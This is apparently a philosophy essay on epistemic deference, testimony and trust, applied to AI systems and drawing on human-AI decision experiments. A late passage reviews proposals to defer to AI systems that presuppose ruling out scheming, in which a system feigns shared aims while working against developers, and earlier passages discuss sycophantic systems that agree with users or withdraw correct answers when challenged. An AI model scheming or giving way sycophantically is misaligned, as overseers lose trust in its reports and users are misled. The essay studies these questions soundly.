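Yudkowsky and the worked example both let the hearer's own assessment of the argument count. The opposite view, preemption, is that it should not count once an authority has spoken. Joseph Raz developed the idea in political philosophy, and Zagzebski adapted it to belief. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, gives Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may know that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but if she treats the law as an authority, she does not weigh these things when deciding to stop. A hearer who accepts an authority's word likewise keeps her other reasons but leaves them out of the decision. Arnon Keren (2007) argues in *Epistemic Authority, Testimony and the Transmission of Knowledge* that to trust a speaker is to treat her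 opinion this way. The opinion gives the hearer a second-order reason, roughly a reason about what to do with her other reasons.

Yudkowsky thinks that a hearer who knows the argument has almost no use for the expert's opinion. Zagzebski's preemption is the opposite view, that a hearer who has an authority's opinion should not use her own assessment of the argument. A doctor who followed Zagzebski would stay at 0.74 whether or not the argument passed her check.

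Raz's main argument is that a hearer who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does on some range of questions does better to follow the authority every time. If she instead formed her own view first and then gave the authority's view some extra weight, she would be wrong as often as the authority in the cases where she ended up agreeing with it, and wrong at her own, higher rate where she still disagreed. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which people and rats predicted whether a light would flash red or green. If it flashes green 75 per cent of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green in about 75 per cent of their guesses, and if those guesses are otherwise random, they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

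Lackey replies that the argument does not support preemption even if it succeeds. People would do as well as the rats if they kept all their reasons and treated the authority's word as strong enough to outweigh them. She also thinks they could do better than the rats by making exceptions, such as when what the authority says is highly doubtful.

That last suggestion works only if the hearer's doubts are reliable. Suppose the doctor has to accept or reject each claim that the pharmacologist endorses. With the numbers from the worked example, she will be right about 74 per cent of the time if she accepts them all, and about 76 per cent if she rejects those whose arguments fail her moderately good check. But if her check is worthless, and one argument in ten fails it regardless of quality, rejecting the claims that fail lowers her accuracy to 69 per cent. Because a worthless check loses more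 accuracy than a moderately good one gains, someone who cannot tell which kind she has may be better off following the pharmacologist.

Worsnip gives the best case for preemption in similar terms. An ideal thinker might be able to give an expert's word a great deal of weight and her own assessment just a little. Real people tend to be overconfident in their own judgement, so leaving their own assessment out altogether may be simpler and safer. The case is strongest when the hearer is incompetent, not merely less competent than the expert. A person without technical training who tries to work out from raw climate data whether human activity is warming the planet seems to be making a mistake even if she happens to get the right answer.

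Lackey's most forceful objection, in Worsnip's view, concerns absurd testimony. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, it seems she ought to believe him despite her overwhelming evidence to the contrary. Zagzebski considers a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She answers that the patient trusts his belief that he should not take so many pills more than he trusts his judgement that the physician is a good guide to his health, so he can stop treating the physician as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient can notice the absurdity only by comparing the instruction with everything else he believes, which is just what weighing reasons involves. She adds that many groups have leaders who teach outrageous things. The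 members often learned their other beliefs from the same leaders, so these teachings do not strike them as absurd, and on Zagzebski's view they are rational to believe them.

A defender of preemption could accept part of this. The hearer might use her own reasons to decide whether somebody is still an authority, but not to adjust how far she believes an authority she has accepted. Lange's proposal for AI systems, to defer by default but hold back in certain circumstances, is similar in practice, although he rejects preemption. The defender's policy is coherent and may be good for overconfident people. But the defender would be conceding that the hearer's own view of what the source says has some bearing on whether she should believe it.

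Worsnip also observes that the objection is weaker when experts broadly agree. It is much harder to imagine most physicians agreeing on an absurd instruction than to imagine one physician giving it. If most did agree, the patient might have to conclude that his sense of what is absurd was wrong, since many scientific truths are counterintuitive.

### The expert as adviser

Instead of preemption, Lackey proposes that we should always treat experts as advisers. An adviser's testimony is evidence to weigh with the rest, as a juror weighs the expert testimony from each side. If jurors treated expert witnesses as authorities, they would have much less to do.

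This changes what a good expert has to be able to do. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist called Matilda has a day off when a patient's scans arrive. A competent colleague reviews them and tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and Matilda then tells the patient. Lackey accepts that Matilda may well know the diagnosis, but thinks she is not in a position to assert it as his doctor, because she could not answer any questions about it. If experts were simply authorities, there would be nothing wrong with her replying "because my colleague said so" if the patient asked why. The example is persuasive about what we expect of experts, but it does not show that the patient lacks a good reason to believe Matilda, since she has accurately passed on a diagnosis that is as reliable as her colleague's judgement.

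One worry about the adviser model is that a complete novice has nothing to weigh against an expert's word. Someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue can hardly treat a forensic scientist's conclusion as one consideration among many. Lackey answers that the novice may still have evidence about the scientist's reliability, and that the testimony can count so heavily that it virtually settles the matter. She compares experts with personal trainers, who sometimes almost do the exercises for their clients and sometimes sit back and watch. Her answer seems right, and it fits the worked example, where a doctor who couldn't follow the pharmacologist's argument at all would have only his word, at 0.74, to weigh.

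Lackey's claim that the model makes it easier to choose between experts who disagree is weaker. She says that even if she cannot tell which expert is more reliable, she can tell who explains things more clearly, listens better and is more open-minded. These are good qualities in an adviser, and some may be signs of reliability. But if unreliable experts explain themselves just as clearly as reliable ones, clarity does not help a hearer decide whom to believe, just as the doctor learned nothing from an explanation that would have passed anyway.

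### Deferring to others about right and wrong

The idle horn is most attractive in ethics. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) discusses a case from the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many people find this more disturbing than if she had taken the friend's word about a train time. If the friend had explained why eating meat is wrong, it seems that Eleanor could have judged the explanation herself, without a laboratory or a medical degree, and the friend's word would have added nothing. Without the explanation, she seems to lack the reasons she should have been looking for.

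Hills holds that someone who accepts a moral view only on another person's word lacks moral understanding. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with Karen, who believes that euthanasia is sometimes permissible only because her partner thinks so. Even if she is right, she cannot say what makes it permissible in those cases or how they differ from cases where it is impermissible. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and Sarah McGrath also argue that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. If Eleanor gives up meat only because her friend told her to, she may be doing the right thing, but she is not doing it for the reasons that make it right.

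If all of this is correct, Eleanor is missing something valuable, but the complaint doesn't bear on premise 2, which is about whether the friend's word adds support to the claim once the reasons are given. It also doesn't follow that she should have ignored her friend. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives at best knowledge and not understanding, and that understanding matters. It points out that relying on testimony could therefore be less than ideal without being bad, and that we might gain no understanding by disregarding a reliable source. Eleanor can believe her friend and still try to work out later why the claim is true.

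Sliwa defends moral testimony by looking at more ordinary cases. In one, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are wealthier than hers, to contribute more. They know the relevant facts, including that his parents would be happy to pay. But they would benefit from the answer "yes", so they do not entirely trust their own judgment, and they ask a friend. In another case, Anna cannot always tell whether an email she has written is rude, and relies on someone with a better ear for tone. Sliwa compares this skill with reading X-rays, which people learn by seeing many of them. Nobody thinks a doctor does wrong by asking a more experienced colleague about an X-ray, and Sliwa sees no important difference in the moral cases.

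Her examples count directly against the idle horn. Anna has the whole email in front of her, and Tom and Sara may have thought of every consideration their friend will. The friend's verdict is still useful because the friend is better placed to weigh those considerations. A full explanation might not correct the couple's judgment, because if they want a particular answer, they may also find fault with good arguments against it.

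Sliwa also explains why some other cases seem so bad. Sam sees a child drowning and telephones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save her. It is disturbing that Sam needs to ask, not that he takes the friend's advice. In other cases, she thinks the trouble comes from controversy over the question or from the person's ulterior motives.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. Deferring to someone who is more likely to be right about a moral question reduces that risk, so morality sometimes requires it. He still agrees that there is "something fishy" about moral deference, and tries to explain what it is without dismissing the feeling as a mistake. His argument depends on being able to tell who is more likely to be right. McGrath doubts that we usually can, because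 morality has no uncontroversial test, and Nguyen considers it a likely cognitive island.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation for the fishiness. Most adults may be about equally good at moral questions, and it is odd in any field to defer to someone who is no better placed than you are. If so, Eleanor has no special reason to replace her own judgement with her friend's. Her friend's opinion would still have some value to her, just as the other diners' arithmetic has some value to someone who is equally good at sums.

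Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, thinks that Hills and Enoch are each partly right. He distinguishes forming a belief on someone's word from keeping it on that basis. If you tell me how arctic foxes in Kamchatka hunt and mate, there is nothing wrong with my still relying on your word 20 years later. But if you tell me that it would be wrong to hunt them to extinction, and after 20 years I still have no other reason to think so, I seem to have failed in some way. Knutzen attributes this failure to an expectation that adults will think about their moral beliefs and take ownership of them, and he thinks it has nothing to do with whether my belief is justified. The expectation creates a presumption against deference that other considerations, such as urgency, can outweigh. If a decision can wait, there is usually time to think, but if it has to be made now, it can be reckless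 not to listen to someone with better judgement.

Someone who thinks we should never form moral beliefs on testimony can still let testimony make her less confident in the beliefs she has. Lee and colleagues point out that becoming less confident, or suspending judgement, does not require adopting a moral belief one fails to understand. Suppose Eleanor had thought carefully about the arguments and decided that eating meat was permissible. If a friend who knew the same arguments disagreed, Eleanor could treat this as a sign that she had misjudged them, and become less sure. The objections from understanding and moral worth would not apply, because she would not have acquired a new moral belief on the friend's word.

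A remaining claim is that ordinary people can assess ethicists' arguments without help, and so never need to defer to them. This matters in politics because governments often ask ethics committees for advice on subjects such as embryo research or who should be vaccinated first. If legislators can judge a committee's arguments for themselves, its members have no more influence than their arguments merit.

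Legislators can often test a report's arguments for themselves, but not always. Some arguments about distributive justice depend on technical results in decision theory or bargaining theory, and some in bioethics depend on details of genetics. A simplified version may give a legislator the gist but not enough detail to test whether the argument works. A 2015 evaluation for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, found that some intended readers considered its reports too difficult. Legislators are also short of time. A legislator who could master a report in six months may have only an afternoon for it. She will then be in much the same position as the doctor who read the pharmacologist's argument, able to spot some mistakes but likely to miss others.

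Some political philosophers would say she should then disregard whatever she cannot follow, because laws in a democracy ought to rest on moral reasons that citizens can understand. That may be a good objection to her voting on the committee's word alone, but it gives her no reason to think the committee is wrong.

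## Whether an AI system can give its word

Philosophers worked out most of the grounds for trust described so far with human sources in mind, and not all of them apply to AI systems. A track record can still be a ground for trusting an AI system. The hospital's pharmacists can audit the drug-warning system much as they would audit a colleague, and perhaps more easily, since they can run it on thousands of old patient records. But an update can replace the audited system with one that behaves differently, whereas a colleague rarely changes that much so suddenly.

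Agreement between AI systems may count for less, because two systems trained on much the same text can share mistakes. Thomas Reid's presumption in favour of speakers is also hard to extend to AI systems, because it rested partly on a human disposition to tell the truth. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, lists sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user, among the features that affect whether anyone should rely on its outputs. However, the ground most in doubt is the one assurance theorists describe.

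### Taking responsibility for a claim

On the assurance view, a speaker gives the hearer a reason to believe a claim by taking responsibility for its truth. Richard Moran, one of its main defenders, contrasts this with evidence. If a doctor notices that a colleague has stopped prescribing a drug, she has evidence that he thinks it dangerous, whatever he meant her to conclude. If he tells her it is dangerous, he also becomes answerable to her. She may ask how he knows and complain if he was careless. In Hinchman's similar version, the speaker invites the hearer's trust.

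This would answer the unfounded horn without supporting reasons or a track record. But taking responsibility for a claim does not obviously make it more likely to be true, since careless people take responsibility too. A nurse who overhears the colleague's remark has received no assurance from him, yet she seems to have as good a reason as the doctor to think the drug dangerous. Perhaps people take more care over claims they will have to answer for, but then their taking responsibility is itself evidence of reliability. The assurance view explains what a hearer may demand of a speaker more convincingly than it explains why she should believe him.

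### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that AI systems cannot take responsibility for claims and therefore cannot testify. They use an account of assertion by the philosopher Robert Brandom. Their argument runs:

1. To assert a claim is to perform an action that makes the speaker responsible for defending the claim with reasons.
2. Only a moral agent can bear that responsibility.
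3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.

On Brandom's account, a person who asserts that a pipe is pure copper should accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. Assertions can also commit speakers to act. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire but isn't about to run has not grasped what the words mean.

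Sparrow and Flenady defend the third step by arguing that to hold a machine responsible, we would have to be able to imagine it feeling remorse or suffering punishment. We tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices, and something that looks like a filing cabinet has nothing comparable. They add that readers can reject this explanation and still accept the argument, as long as they agree for some other reason that machines are not moral agents. Most people who write about the question agree that machines are not.

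They conclude that a machine's output is no reason in itself to believe anything, and that a person has to vouch for it. A manufacturer or regulator has usually done so already, which makes this need easy to miss. But the person who vouches may be no better able to check the outputs than anyone else. If someone disputes a warning, "the machine said so" is at best an excuse. It may also be unjust for a hospital to hold a doctor responsible for the system's claims when she did not and could not vouch for them.

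Part of Sparrow and Flenady's argument is less convincing now. They write that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop when a light turns red. Driverless cars, which they mention in their opening paragraph, do stop at red lights, so the argument has to depend on responsibility rather than on an inability to act.

Bell reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and current AI systems probably have no intentions, so he calls their outputs "pseudotestimony". He suggests that philosophers can still model AI systems as testifiers if they keep track of where the comparison fails. They can then ask how a layperson should choose between two AI systems that disagree, as Goldman asked about two experts, without claiming that either system means what it displays.

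### Treating an output as a reading

A thermometer is not a moral agent either, yet a nurse who reads 39.5 degrees on one has an excellent reason to think her patient has a fever. The reading only needs to depend on the temperature in the right way. An AI system's warning that two drugs are unsafe together can also be evidence, if it appears much more often when they are unsafe than when they are safe.

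Brandom describes a parrot trained to squawk "Rawk! That is red!" at red things. He accepts that a listener can conclude from the squawk that something red is in front of the parrot, because the squawks and the red things reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks. They also allow that a person of sound judgement may be justified in vouching for a system because she has observed over time that it is reliable.

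That concession weakens their claim that outputs are worthless as evidence until someone vouches for them. Suppose the doctor had carried out the pharmacists' audit herself. She would be responsible for believing the 501st warning, but it would be more likely to be true because of the 480 confirmed warnings, not because she was willing to answer for it.

The unfounded horn therefore fails for an AI system with a good track record, as it does for a human expert with one. But the doctor loses several things if she treats the system as an instrument. If she challenges a pharmacologist, he owes her an answer, and his answer usually helps her. She can challenge the AI system too, but its reply is another instrument reading, and somebody has to measure how reliable such replies are.

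Suppose that 96 per cent of an AI system's warnings are correct, and that when challenged it withdraws 60 per cent of its false warnings and 20 per cent of its correct ones. A withdrawn warning still has about an 89 per cent chance of being correct, so the doctor should still take it seriously. If the system is sycophantic and withdraws 40 per cent of both kinds, the chance stays at 96 per cent and a withdrawal gives her no information.

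A chatbot's retraction also means less than a person's. A pharmacologist who says he was wrong should stop making the claim and tell others who relied on it, whereas a chatbot that produces the words "I was mistaken" in one conversation may repeat the claim to another doctor an hour later. Blaming the chatbot isn't useful either. The prospect of blame gives a pharmacologist a reason to be careful, which is partly why his word is worth something. The hospital can blame the company that sold the software, which gives the company a reason to make a good product, but nobody at the company considered this patient.

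The doctor still has a ground for believing an ordinary warning, but this leaves her little to rely on except the system's measured reliability. Nobody can measure that reliability for a drug so new that the warnings can't be checked.

### Informants and instruments

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people ordinarily treat chatbots as informants rather than mere sources of information, a distinction Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig. An informant is a speaker whom one can challenge, correct and suspect of dishonesty. A mere source, such as a thermometer, provides information without taking part in an exchange, and people check its calibration rather than its honesty. Users argue with chatbots, accept their apologies as corrections and become annoyed when they are evasive. Petruzella's evidence, however, is mostly the reader's own experience and the way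 companies design chatbots.

Petruzella argues that people dismiss what AI systems say selectively. Nobody objects that a chatbot is "just saying that" when it states that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, but people often do when it states that it finds a problem interesting. They take its reports of uncertainty seriously, because these are useful, but dismiss its reports of enjoyment, which might create moral obligations towards it. Petruzella also thinks that people accept a system's denial that it has feelings but explain away an affirmation as a product of its training, although training shapes both. He compares this with testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against a group. He objects that people who dismiss all reports of feelings from AI systems in advance could not find out if they were wrong, but he does not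 claim that the systems have feelings or that anyone is wronging them.

Petruzella himself sets out much of a good case for treating the two kinds of claim differently. A system learns about 1066 from historians, whose methods are fairly reliable. It learns to write "I find this interesting" from texts about human beings, which supply the vocabulary but no information about the system. If the battle had taken place in 1067, the historians would probably have written that, and the system would probably repeat it. But a system trained on human writing might well produce "I find this interesting" whether or not anything interested it. Petruzella argues that if training contaminates reports of feelings, it should contaminate historical answers too. This seems wrong, because training on accurate histories makes the historical answers reliable.

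He replies that human reports of feelings have no such documented basis either, and that we accept them because we think people have access to their own states. We may assume this of other people because they are biologically similar to us, but he argues that the similarity matters only as a sign of whichever features produce experience, and a machine might have those features too. This is a fair point about whether machines could have feelings, but it gives a user no reason to think that a particular chatbot's reports depend on its states. Petruzella mentions early interpretability work that might begin to provide such a reason.

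The case for selectivity also implies that if the reports carry little information, so do the denials, which some sceptics may not like. Petruzella cites people with depersonalisation disorder, who may sincerely report that they have no real inner life while plainly still having experiences. He proposes that researchers treat affirmations and denials alike, and specify in advance what evidence would change their minds.

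A similar problem arises when the doctor asks the drug-warning system to explain a warning. Training on medical texts can make a language model good at giving supporting reasons, such as the danger of low potassium. But those texts describe pharmacology and doctors' reasoning, not the model's own computation, so they give it no obvious way to report its operative reasons. Researchers can at least test such reports, which is much harder to do with reports of feelings.

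### Artificial epistemic authorities

Lange puts less weight on whether AI systems can mean anything by their outputs. He uses Christoph Jäger's definition, on which an epistemic authority is a source that someone correctly believes is able and prepared to help her achieve a goal such as forming true beliefs, because it is in a much better position than she is. Lange argues that some AI systems qualify, and calls them artificial epistemic authorities. Some accounts of authority would exclude these systems because they lack beliefs and do not intend to communicate, but he thinks this counts against those accounts.

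Lange nevertheless rejects preemption for these systems, and thinks the usual objections to it are stronger for them than for human experts. A system's excellent record may lead a doctor to assume that its output already reflects everything she knows, when nobody entered the relevant fact. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves, which can alert a hearer to a mistake, but an AI system may give no such warning. This is more true of software that displays only a score than of a chatbot, although a chatbot's hedges may not coincide with its errors. Lange also worries that because AI systems increasingly influence what people read, the systems may shape the beliefs people would need to notice that something was wrong.

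His alternative is the rule described earlier: defer by default, with four exceptions. He calls it a total evidence view because the system's output is added to the user's other reasons instead of replacing them. He thinks this would help experts keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for the exceptions. It would also give people a reason, independent of moral or political values, to oversee AI systems, since a person may notice evidence that the system lacks.

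The total evidence view does little to explain how a user could come to have a ground for trust. Lange limits his question to authorities that the user has already recognised, and on Jäger's definition she must be right that they are authorities. Lange does say what would establish a system's authority, including sustained accuracy on the subject, continuing checks and some means of detecting when an exception applies. He thinks few current systems meet this standard, though some medical imaging systems come close. So the view explains how to use a source whose reliability somebody has established, but the response to the unfounded horn has to come from the evidence of reliability.

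Under Lange's rule, the doctor should not simply defer to the system's warning about the new drug, because it lies outside the domain in which anyone has validated the system. This agrees with the weaker version of premise 3, on which a good record with other questions is not enough.

The exception for evidence that the system plausibly missed is hard to apply without knowing something about the system's operative reasons. When the patient mentions that he has stopped taking his heart drug, the doctor may not be able to tell whether the system took this into account. Lange sensibly suggests that the doctor could tell the system and ask again, but the doctor would then need some reason to think that it responds correctly to new information.

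### Good reasons that were not the system's own

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think people should worry less about operative reasons. They argue that we can trust a system if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can discover how it reached them.

They are especially critical of programs that explain an opaque model's decisions after the fact. One of them, LIME, builds a simple linear formula that gives the same answer as the model in a particular case. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, the formula might imply that he would have got one with a higher income. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a different formula, because a straight line can follow a curve closely near one point but not everywhere. Steve's formula agrees with the refusal, but it doesn't show what led to it, which is what he wanted to know.

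Babic and colleagues add that even a correct explanation need not produce trust. In one example, a simple and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donated organs gives patients a worse chance if they drive red sports cars, so anyone who understood the algorithm would trust it less.

They want people to ask instead whether good reasons support the decision. They compare this to an appeal in an American federal court, where the appeals judge assesses the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not usually try to discover what really moved him. Similarly, if an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, they think people should justify or criticise his position by considering his need, his chances of surviving the operation, and whether race played an improper role. They want people to do this moral reasoning themselves and not leave it to software.

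This proposal leads back to the idle horn. Suppose the drug-warning system issued its warning because of the patient's ward, and a pharmacologist later writes a sound case for the warning based on the patient's potassium level. The warning is now justifiable, but once the doctor has checked the pharmacologist's case, that case would support her belief just as well if the system had displayed nothing.

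Babic and colleagues discuss a related objection by Robbins, who argues that people who already know which considerations should decide a question don't need machine learning. They reply that people may know the right considerations without knowing how to weigh them. A law school might decide to select students only by university grades and admission test scores, and still need a system to find the combination of the two that picks out the most talented.

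This reply gives the system's output a point. Grades and test scores are the right considerations, but the system may still weigh them badly. To find out, the school would have to see how the students it selected turned out. The ground for trusting the output is therefore the system's reliability, which Babic and colleagues also require, rather than the existence of a good justification.

Their comparison with appeals supports this conclusion. Appeals judges normally accept the trial court's findings of fact, including its view of which witnesses were credible, and the doctor is also asking a question of fact. Babic and colleagues also admit that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. A bribed judge might have reached the same verdict whatever the facts, just as a system that responds to the ward might have issued the same warning whatever the patient's potassium level. Operative reasons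 matter in such cases because they affect whether anyone should rely on the source next time.

The proposal works better for decisions than for factual claims. If Tom's place in the queue is fair, he may have no further complaint about how the algorithm arrived at it. But the doctor wants to know whether two drugs are unsafe together, and a good argument that they are does not make them unsafe.

### Proposals to defer on work that is hard to check

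Some writers want people to rely on AI systems for far more than individual claims. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses letting AI systems do almost all the work of developing safer and more capable successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. People would find much of this work very hard to check.

The post assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming, in which a system pretends to share their aims while working against them, and other problems that would make tests misleading, such as tampering with the training data. Trust would then rest mainly on tests of how the systems behave. The results would have to hold for tasks that nobody can check and for projects too large or risky to try out beforehand, so the author also wants developers to understand why their training methods should work.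 The author thinks such tests could help developers improve the systems, but does not expect them to give a high level of assurance. Another ground for trust is the hope that systems that are trustworthy enough at the start will make later ones more trustworthy. The author is fairly confident that something like this can happen, but unsure how it works or how hard it would be to achieve.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. The author is a blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. In the author's view, people should first have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. That evidence could come from consistently good behaviour in important situations where the systems could have misbehaved,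 or from interpretability evidence about their motives. The systems should also be intelligent enough for the decisions, have stable preferences, and be willing to revise their values for good reasons.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests gathering evidence of the systems' philosophical ability by asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better than the best humans, and by designing tests of philosophical skill. The systems should also have made good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company. People would then make most high-stakes decisions in consultation with them for a period. Once people had some assurance that the systems were good at philosophy, they could ask them whether there are objective moral truths. The essay leaves how to get that assurance to later pieces.

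## Experiments on people who are shown an AI system's reasons

In the worked example, the doctor's gain from reading an argument depended on how much more often sound arguments passed her check than unsound ones. Researchers can get some idea of this difference in real people by giving them advice from an AI system, some of it wrong, and comparing how often they accept right and wrong advice with and without the system's reasons.

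A rise in people's overall accuracy does not show that the reasons help them tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 84 per cent of the time. Its users accept 80 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, so they end up right about 75 per cent of the time. The system then starts to explain itself, and both acceptance rates rise by 10 points. The users are now right 82 per cent of the time, but only because they accept more answers from a system that is usually right. They would do better still if they accepted all of them. If the system were right only half the time, the same rise in acceptance would leave their accuracy unchanged at 65 per cent.

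### Early studies of explained advice

Many early experiments could not show whether explanations helped people judge when to rely on an AI system or just made them rely on it more. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had made people more accurate. In all but possibly one, the system alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

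For their own experiment, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the system and unaided people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had roughly 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether a beer review or a book review was positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the system's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions. Participants earned more for right answers and learned after each question whether their answer was correct.

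Seeing the system's answers made people more accurate, but adding explanations brought no measurable further improvement. On beer reviews, the system alone was right 84 per cent of the time and unaided people 82 per cent. People who saw its answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, people who saw explanations were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the others when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the system's mistakes on that task and learned to rely on it less.

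People wrote the law school explanations, because no program at the time could write good ones. One of the researchers condensed a preparation book's explanations of the right answers, then wrote equally confident arguments for the wrong answers in the same style. This is a fair test of how people respond to a source that can make a plausible case for anything, but it doesn't show how they would respond to one whose explanations get noticeably worse when it is wrong.

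### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the system's answer. In its main example, a system says that there is a way through a maze. The user would have to solve the maze to check this, but if the system also draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a film review are less useful, because a review can contain all the highlighted praise and still end by calling the film terrible.

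Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies and recorded whether people helped by an AI system had outperformed both the system alone and people working alone. In five cases the explanation let people verify the system's answer, and people with the system outperformed both in all five. In the other 24 it did not, and they outperformed both in only three. Even in those three, the explanations may have contributed nothing, because people also outperformed both when they saw only the system's answers and confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the studies differed in many other ways.

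Fok and Weld's thesis is close to an empirical version of the idle horn. Someone who has traced the route believes that there is a way through because she has seen it, and the system's "yes" gives her no further support. Their arithmetic shows that a system can help someone even when its word is almost worthless. Suppose a person can sort 80 per cent of pictures correctly into 1,000 categories, and a system is right about only 10 per cent. If the system's explanations let her recognise every correct answer, she can accept those and classify the rest herself, raising her accuracy to 82 per cent.

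But the thesis is about when explanations help, whereas the idle horn is about whether the source's word adds anything. Fok and Weld accept that following a system without any explanation can be reasonable if it has been right more often than the user. They do not count this as a success for the user and system combined, because someone who always follows a system cannot outperform it. The doctor could still do much better by following the drug-warning system than by guessing.

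Fok and Weld also treat verification as a matter of degree. If the system draws nine-tenths of the route, the user has to search for the rest or take the system's word for it. In another variation, the user has to decide which of three exits is nearest, and the system draws a path to one of them. She can confirm that the path is open but not that it is the shortest. They predict that this explanation would not help much, whereas drawing the shortest path to each exit would. The drug warning is more like the one-path version. The doctor can confirm that the patient's potassium is low, but she cannot tell from the screen whether some other fact about him makes the combination acceptable.

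Even when people could check an answer, they may not bother. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. Their participants looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI system, while the researchers varied the effort and benefit of doing the task themselves. In some of these situations, explanations made people less likely to agree with the system when it was wrong. This counts against the view that people are incapable of using explanations critically. However, a maze is unusually easy to check, and the experiments don't show how much effort a busy doctor would think a warning deserved.

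Something similar seems to happen when people search for information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which explanations and links to sources reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers. Few participants looked at the sources, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from checking.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, a person and a system together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the system and to lose when the system was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update in which AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, reports an average loss of 0.35 standard deviations.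 These figures cover many kinds of assistance, not only explanations, and a combination that does worse than the system may still do better than the person would have done alone. But if people could reliably recognise the system's mistakes, having the final say should not make the results less accurate.

### Reasons written in prose

In the early experiments, most explanations were highlights or lists of important factors. Current systems can write out their reasons fluently, and often show some form of chain of thought before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that this makes people more likely to defer, because they see what looks like a person thinking and so treat the system as something that can reason. If they also believe it is cleverer than they are, they let its reasoning replace their own.

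The paper reports no experiment of its own on this and calls the evidence from everyday use largely anecdotal. It relies on earlier clinical studies. In one, a system's explanations contradicted established medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made laypeople more prone to follow the system uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The paper recommends that people stop asking AI systems for their reasons. That goes too far, since explanations have helped people with mazes and with finding facts, and the physicians' results suggest that the effect of explanations depends greatly on who reads them.

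Two recent experiments concern moral and personal advice, where nobody can trace a route to the right answer. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation. Each participant saw replies from three AI advisers. For someone who cared more about other people than about achievement, the replies were:

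- go, because being there shows that you care;
- go, because it will strengthen your reputation;
- stay at home, because looking after a friendship also means not overextending yourself.

"Right advice" in the title means the option that fits the participant's own values, and the second adviser gives it for the wrong reasons. When the researchers asked participants which adviser they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants chose the third, who shared their values but recommended the opposite course, 40 per cent of the time. They chose the first 31 per cent of the time and the second 29 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may go to an adviser for an alternative they can take seriously, not only for confirmation. If so, participants were treating the system much as Lackey thinks we should treat experts.

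That preference did not carry over when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. They were also more reluctant to give an adviser a larger role, declining all three in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult and 38 per cent of choices about whom to let act for them. The experiment measured which adviser people chose, not whether they believed or followed the advice. It also used the questionnaire to infer which option suited each person, so some participants may actually have preferred the course the third adviser recommended.

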